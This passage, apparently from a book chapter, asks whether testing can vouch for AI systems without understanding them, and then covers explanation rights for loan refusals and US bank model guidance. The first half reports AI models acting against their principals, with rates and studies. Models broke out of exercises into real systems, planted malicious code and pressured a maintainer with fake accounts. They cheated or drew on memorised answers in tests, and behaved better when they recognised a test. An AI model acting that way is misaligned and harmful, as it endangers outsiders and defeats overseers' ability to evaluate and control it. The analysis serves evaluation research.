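The police force in the last example can calculate an upper limit on its error rate because it checks a random sample of the interviews it records. Most testing happens before the model is in use, on questions that somebody has chosen. The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure holds only if those questions resemble the ones the model will be given in use, and if the scoring measures what the testers think it measures. Premise 3, that testing can give enough assurance without understanding, depends on both conditions.

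### Uses that the test left out

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a test and those in use. Suppose a model fails on 0.1 per cent of short tasks and 5 per cent of long ones. If nine in ten test tasks are short, it will fail on about 0.6 per cent of the test. If half the tasks in use are long, it will fail on about 2.6 per cent of them. Testers who know the mix in use can correct for this by calculation, unless the test leaves out a kind of task that occurs in use.

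Anthropic's tests had such a gap. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September it published an assessment of these incidents and a further one. The models had to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

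Tests before release had not warned Anthropic of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave some signs of being real and others of being simulated. When it later built a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1, also newer, in 33 per cent. An AI auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour in these runs, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would give.

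The length of a task can matter as much as its subject. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A short test of obedience would have given a result closer to the first figure, but the models in these incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours.

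The old tests were also a poor guide when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one of them on extra exercises, some of which rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The other version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

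### Questions that the model has already seen

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was until recently a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the report and writes a fix, which must pass automatic checks that the model cannot see.

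The problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, come from public software projects that many companies use to train models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

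OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so leaked knowledge on this scale could be mistaken for half a year of progress. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from memory.

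Memorised questions do not count towards n in the 3/n rule. If a model passes all 10,000 questions in a test but had already seen 9,000 of them, only the other 1,000 count, so the upper bound on its failure rate on new questions is 0.3 per cent rather than 0.03 per cent.

### Tests that measure something else

The same benchmark often failed to measure programming ability even when the model had not seen the answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

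- In 49, the checks insisted on details of one particular repair and rejected others that worked. One required a function with a name that the report never mentioned.
- In 26, the checks tested for things the report did not ask for. One report described a single fault, but the checks covered three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The auditors chose problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are still 16 per cent of all 500. If no model could pass them without leaked knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84 per cent, only a little above the best score at the time.

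Three experts had checked each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI chose the 500, but these faults remained. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so the two errors can partly cancel and leave a score that looks reasonable. A model can also pass by cheating, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

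### Abilities that a weak test does not bring out

A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability might succeed under other conditions, so researchers try to get its best performance, which they call elicitation. UK AISI measured how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It let several of them use up to 100 million tokens of text, and they kept getting further as the limit rose. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated them. The institute also found that raising such limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

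Test results can also fail to carry over when attackers make more attempts than testers did. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

Testers can spend more, try more often and retrain the model to bring out what it can do, as the auditors in the sandbagging study did. They can do all of this without understanding the network, so weak elicitation is partly a problem of money and time. But testers still have no general way of knowing when they have reached the model's limit.

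### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test item as more test-like than a random item from real use 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. This shows that models of that time could often recognise a test when asked, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

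In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 attacked people who were not part of it. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' chains of thought to see why some models held back.

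| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
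| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean records, but Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical difficulties, so it might attack where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

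This affects the 3/n limit. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, so the limit on its rate of attempts in such exercises would be 1 per cent if the runs were independent. Suppose that it recognised the test in 80 per cent of them (an invented figure) and would always behave well when it did. Only the other 60 runs would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit for that behaviour would be about 5 per cent.

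### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers can look inside a network to investigate how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. In alignment tests before its release in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well after doing so. The company's researchers looked for activation patterns that distinguished prompts resembling tests from prompts resembling ordinary use. They then suppressed these patterns during the tests and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

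Suppressing some of the patterns, but not others, made the model misbehave more often. The effect was moderate, since even with the patterns suppressed, the model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better. Recognition therefore seems to have accounted for only part of its good results.

A tester without access to the activations could not have made this comparison. Such a tester could tell the model that the situation is real, but that changes the prompt and may make the model more suspicious. The intervention keeps the scenario the same and changes only the network's internal state. If a model misbehaved in 1 scenario out of 100 normally and in 6 with its recognition of the test suppressed, the testers would have reason to expect a rate closer to 6 in 100 in real use.

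Changing a model's activations can disturb it in ways unrelated to recognising a test, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated patterns equally strongly. The study may also have missed some of the patterns the model uses to recognise a test, in which case the true effect would be larger. It is therefore good evidence that testing may need help from interpretability, but it does not show that interpretability can already supply a corrected failure rate.

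### Models that take the real world for a test

In the 2026 incidents, the models made the opposite mistake, or at least wrote as if they had. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic said the incidents it had found happened because the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

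Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it seems to have interpreted them in whatever way let it continue.

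The researchers also edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. At one point, this led the model to write that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from continuing with its original plan.

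Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 in place, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It would have scored well on a test that asked only for its judgement, but the score would not have predicted its behaviour.

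Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, one of Anthropic's interpretability tools produced descriptions of the model's activations suggesting that it internally represented the situation as real. But the tool can invent details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Testers could thus misread results in either direction. A model may behave worse in a simulation than in use if it treats its actions as having no real effects, and better if it treats the situation as a possible alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring bad behaviour whenever a model describes its surroundings as fake, since models have given the same description while attacking real people. They also cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from real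 use.

A single reassuring run can also mislead. An internal Anthropic research model broke into an outside system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, allowing up to ten more actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

### More realistic tests and replays of real use

Defenders of testing can accept all these failures and reply that the tests need to improve. More realistic scenarios are the most obvious improvement. Anthropic has added its misconfigured exercise to the tests it runs before release, and is adding impossible tasks and runs of thousands of turns. These changes address the gaps the company now knows about, but it thinks others probably remain.

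Realistic tests become harder to build as models improve. In the AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Even a perfectly convincing scenario may fail to reveal sabotage. UK AISI found no sabotage of research in three earlier Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

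The most realistic tests run in the real world, which puts outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber testing at the time, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defends the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring."

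Testers can also replay real usage by giving a new model the requests that people sent to an old one. OpenAI's system card describes forecasting misbehaviour this way, using simulations based on the company's internal coding traffic. Because the requests are real, they avoid much of the artificiality that makes a test recognisable, and their mix matches past use. But a replay is exact only until the new model does something the old one didn't. If it opens a different file, for example, the file's contents may be missing from the record, and a simulator then has to invent them. Past traffic also excludes uses that begin after the new model's release.

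### Staged release and monitoring

A company can release a model to a few users first, so that its early record comes from real use. Suppose that people will eventually use a model a million times a day, and that a fault appears once in 50,000 uses. If the company starts with 1 per cent of that use, it should expect the fault about once in five days, and can repair it before full release, when it would appear 20 times a day. This approach works well against evaluation awareness, because there is no test for the model to recognise. It is weaker against distribution shift, since the first users may differ from later ones, and weaker still against faults so serious that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

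Monitoring continues this process after full release. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its released models normally have filters that block cyberattacks, which Anthropic had switched off for the exercises. Those filters would have stopped all three incidents. A more general check on its coding agent's actions would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7 per cent of the research model's.

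Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. But removing the reasoning would not always help, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

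Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in that happened in January 2026, which the company identified only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. A company that finds such a failure months later can withdraw the model and warn the people affected, but it cannot undo what happened.

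## Reasons owed to the people affected

Suppose a lender's network decides on loans, and careful testing has correctly found that it is right 97 per cent of the time. It refuses an applicant who has a steady income, £9,000 of debt and, according to her credit file, two missed payments. Someone else with the same name missed those payments. If governance needs nothing that only an explanation supplies (premise 4), the lender can treat her properly without explaining anything.

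### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Say that 400 out of 10,000 applicants would fail to repay. A model that is right about 97 per cent of applicants makes 300 mistakes, but the figure does not show which kind:

| Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Total refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0% |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 33% |
| 200 | 100 | 500 | 40% |
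| 300 | 0 | 700 | 43% |

The applicant therefore can't conclude that her refusal has only a 3 per cent chance of being wrong. (A lender who approved everyone would be right 96 per cent of the time.) A fuller test report could show which row applies, but to find out, the lender would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. Even then, knowing that 40 per cent of refusals were mistakes would not tell her whether she was one of the 200 good borrowers or one of the 300 defaulters.

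The network may also have worked correctly, since people with two missed payments are riskier. The fault is in her file, so testing the network on correct records would not reveal it.

Two counterfactual explanations could both be true of her case: the network would have approved the loan without the missed payments, and it would have approved it if her debt had been below £6,000. With the first, she could contest the missed payments, which were a stranger's. If she followed the second, she would pay off £3,000 to make up for them. Bordt and colleagues found that a bank can often choose among many such explanations, so a right to "an explanation" may not get her the one she needs.

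### Contesting the refusal, finding unlawful grounds and assigning blame

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that people usually need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. To correct a wrong fact, a loan applicant might need only a copy of the data the lender used, though an explanation would tell her which of perhaps hundreds of entries to check. To challenge the reasoning, she needs to know how the network used the data. If it counted a year of parental leave as a sign of unreliability, she would have a good objection even if every fact in her file were correct.

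Buijsman also draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's idea of a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules they live under to plan ahead and to get mistakes corrected. A lender could meet part of this need by publishing the network's purpose, error rates and known biases. That would help someone who objects to the lender's use of the network in general, but not someone who objects to a particular refusal.

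Another argument for giving reasons is that they can reveal unlawful grounds for a decision, such as sex or race, though testing can largely do this too. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's reply that statistics on outcomes are enough to identify bias. Simple totals can mislead, since a network might count part-time work against women only and a short job history against men only, and still refuse 10 per cent of each sex. But a tester can change the recorded sex in every application, run the network again and count the decisions that change. An applicant cannot run this test herself, so she depends on the lender or a regulator to do it.

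Explanations can also help establish who is responsible. If the refusal was due to the missed payments, the fault probably lies with the credit bureau that mixed up two people's files. If it was due to the parental leave, the fault lies with whoever built or approved the network. A legislature could make the lender liable in either case, so the applicant could get compensation without anyone explaining the refusal. But somebody would still have to find the cause to prevent the next mix-up.

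### Opaque people and opaque machines

A human loan officer might not explain the refusal any better. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They quote a researcher who says much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed person has a better chance of a loan. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Judges give reasons, but appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

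Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they reject the demand to see a system's inner workings, which nobody makes of a human brain. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is a good explanation even though it leaves out her neurons. They would accept a similar level of detail from a machine, such as how much each factor counted or what would have had to be different to change the decision. How much transparency people can demand should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

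Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

Hill rejects the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Its first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and its second is that, if so, nobody should worry that it ought to be more transparent. Facts about human brains don't establish the second premise, because the applicant might be owed better reasons than either the officer or the network usually provides. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in two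 kinds of situations.

In the loan case, a human officer's stated reason is useful even if it isn't the real one. Suppose the officer cites two missed payments but actually disliked the applicant's clothes. If the applicant proves that the missed payments weren't hers, the officer has to approve the loan or find another reason, and a manager can see which the officer did. A list of factors produced by software has this effect only if the lender agrees to reconsider when one of them turns out to be wrong.

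The network is easier to test than the officer, though, because the lender can delete the missed payments from the record, run the network again and see exactly what the decision would have been. An officer asked to reconsider the case without them would still remember the first decision and might want to defend it.

One might still hold the network to a higher standard because it decides far more cases. An officer's odd habit affects one branch, whereas a fault in a score that many banks use could shut the applicant out of all of them. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this only makes mistakes more serious, and that a person with the same reach should face the same standard. That seems right, but the applicant's claim to an explanation remains as strong as before.

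### Decisions that need no reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general rule that AI must be explicable. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she started dancing. On this view, a bank can use an opaque program to flag a suspicious card payment, since the customer then confirms or denies it, and an emergency operator can use one that listens for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins cites accuracy of 93 per cent for such a program and 73 per cent for human operators, and says it detected cases 30 seconds sooner on average.

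He gives refusing a loan as one example of a decision that needs an explanation, and concludes that lenders should not use opaque machine learning for it. His objection therefore narrows the range of decisions for which premise 4 is false, but does not make the premise true. He also rejects the assumption that the lender has to use the network.

He also argues that an explanation is useful only if a person can check that the network relied on acceptable considerations. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, he says, they can write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

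The catch is weaker than it looks, because a lender may know that debt and job history are acceptable grounds without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning can estimate those weights from past loans and still produce a readable model, such as a scorecard. Robbins accepts that machine learning could help discover new considerations, which developers would then write into a conventional program. This brings him close to Rudin, who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions.

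Robbins thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system. An applicant who learns that her debt was too high for her income cannot judge whether that justifies a refusal, but a loan officer can. But the applicant can catch errors that the officer can't. In the case of the mixed-up file, an officer who reads "two missed payments" sees an acceptable reason and confirms the refusal, because only the applicant knows that the payments aren't hers.

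*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be hard or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. A lender could follow this advice by refusing fewer good borrowers and letting everyone appeal to an officer for a fresh decision. The appeal might well correct a mistaken refusal without any explanation of the first decision. But the applicant would have to guess what evidence to bring, and might bring payslips when she needed proof of identity.

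### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually contest it and can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lenders cannot easily avoid these rules by buying a credit score from another company. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

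In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that rated her credit standing as very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the real assessment had led to the refusal.

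An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also let the customer check its answer by listing the scores that other people had received in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different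 data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This ruling requires much less than explaining what the network's units do, but the explanation must be true. The customer's contradictory score shows why that matters. A counterfactual explanation can meet this standard even for a deep network, because a court's expert can check whether it is true.

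Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles the person affected to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment.

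Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027 but did not amend Article 86. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their dates. However, under the same regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts unchanged systems from Article 86 too. If a lender rejects an applicant in December 2026, she may therefore have a right that is formally in force but that she cannot use against the lender's existing network.

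### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender may not say only that she failed to reach the required score, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

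For lenders that use scoring, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose that more points are better:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 14 | 20 |
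| Debt | 15 | 22 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 4 points short on payment history and 7 on debt, so the main reason is debt. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on payment history and 9 on debt, so the main reason is payment history. Only the second answer would lead her to the mistake in her file. With a scorecard, anyone can at least check the subtraction. A deep network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate them with a method such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group.

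The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it said that a lender cannot pick the closest item from a sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders must give specific reasons whether or not the two circulars still stand, because the Act and the regulation require it.

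For the applicant with the mixed-up file, the three laws would probably lead to answers like these:

| Law | An answer that would probably be enough | An answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "We used your income, debt and payment record. Without the two missed payments, we would have approved the loan." | The network's formula, or "we gave your data equal weighting" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "The network recommended refusal because of missed payments and debt, and an officer agreed." | "We use AI to support our decisions." |
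| US Regulation B | "Two missed payments; too much debt for your income." | "Your score was too low." |

### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Most experiments on this question study people who use a model's advice, such as doctors, rather than people subject to its decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations improved them no further than showing how confident the system was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

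Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate without help. Advice from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation in the form of a heat map on the X-ray. The researchers also made deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

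Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned in 2021 that explanations offer a "false hope" in health care. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted on a heat map is likely to assume that the model found whatever a doctor would have looked for there. They did not think current methods could justify trust in a decision about a single patient, and recommended thorough validation instead. They still considered explanations useful for finding faults in a model during development.

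The experiments that Buijsman reviews are mostly discouraging too. Lists of important features and counterfactual explanations did little or nothing to improve people's decisions, but they also didn't make people better at predicting what the model would do. Buijsman infers that the explanations failed to make the models understandable, so these studies provide little evidence about what a good explanation could do.

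Accurate advice without an explanation does not always improve people's decisions. In one study he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time without advice and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. They usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates less well with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the more accurate system. A model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, which is also a problem for premise 3.

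Buijsman cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which people were less likely to accept a system's wrong answers when given explanations designed to make the answers easier to check. The heat maps may have done so little because they don't make checking easier, since a clinician who has seen one still has to make the diagnosis. A reason like "two missed payments" is much easier to check, at least for someone who has her own bank statements. But none of these experiments involved refused applicants, so it remains a guess that explanations would help them more than they helped the clinicians.

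### Decisions that somebody can explain

The mixed-up file shows that premise 4 is false for loan refusals. The applicant could not learn from any test record, however good, that two entries in her file caused the refusal. She does not need an account of the whole network, because the lender can find the decisive entries by running the network on altered copies of her application.

This works less well when many small factors combine to produce a refusal, because no short list of changes would describe it fairly. For such cases, Buijsman advises giving the network a different job, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to it. A lender could use the network to pick out files that seem to mix up two people, or applications that deserve a longer look, and leave the decision to an officer or a scorecard. The lender might lose some accuracy, but it could tell applicants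 why it refused them.

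## What regulators ask for

A refused loan applicant wants to know which entries in her file led to the refusal, while a bank supervisor wants to know whether the lender's network could cause large losses, or unlawful treatment of thousands of people, before anyone at the lender noticed. Lenders already use such networks, so supervisors have had to decide how much explanation and how much testing to demand while researchers still disagree about how useful each is. American bank supervisors have worked on this longer than most, issuing guidance on models in 2011 and replacing it in April 2026.

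### What changed in the American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to examine a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it in use. Few banks used deep networks then, and the guidance covered explanation only indirectly. For example, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the regulators expected business staff to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense.

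The OCC was more explicit in a 2021 handbook for its examiners. It defined explainability as the extent to which a bank's staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, and said the level required depended on the use and the risk. It told examiners to discuss with managers how the bank made sure its staff had this understanding.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. A law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), brings out the main differences:

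| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including purely mathematical ones | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Evidence | Design, outcomes and monitoring, with detailed procedures | The same three, described briefly |
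| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Force | Guidance, though often applied more strictly than the agencies intended | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism by itself |

The most important change for deep networks is in how a bank can show that a model's design is sound. With a logistic regression, a reviewer can ask why a short job history should make default more likely and check that the coefficient has the expected sign, but a deep network has no such coefficient. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than a review of the theory.

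Benchmarking means comparing one model with another. Suppose a lender runs its network and its old logistic regression on the same 10,000 applications, and they agree on 9,400. Of the other 600, the network approves 350 that the regression refuses. The regression predicts 35 defaults among these 350, but a year later only 14 have defaulted, so the network was better for this group. The lender can't make the same check on the 250 applicants whom only the network refused, because it never lent to them. It also doesn't learn why the two models disagreed.

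The agencies offer benchmarking, a kind of testing, as an alternative to interpretability measures. A bank could therefore collect all the evidence that holistic governance calls for, on design, outcomes and use, without explaining any of its network's outputs. It would still have to document the network's purpose, the assumptions behind it and the choice of data, but people made those decisions, so the bank can record them without knowing what any unit in the network does.

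The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before anyone has validated it. In that case, they expect the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, for example by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies can still act against a bank whose poor control of its models is unsafe or breaks the law, and banks still have a separate duty to tell refused applicants why they were refused.

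### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, so the guidance may not cover a three-line scorecard, one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. These two categories include many of the models that are hardest to interpret.

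In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Banks and the public could then comment before the agencies decide what to do. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request.

Regulators have begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks.

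On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The title of the bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), follows a recent executive order that uses the term for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence, not just systems far more capable than people.

The OCC (2026) suggests rating a system by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. When the possible consequences are more serious, a system may need less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

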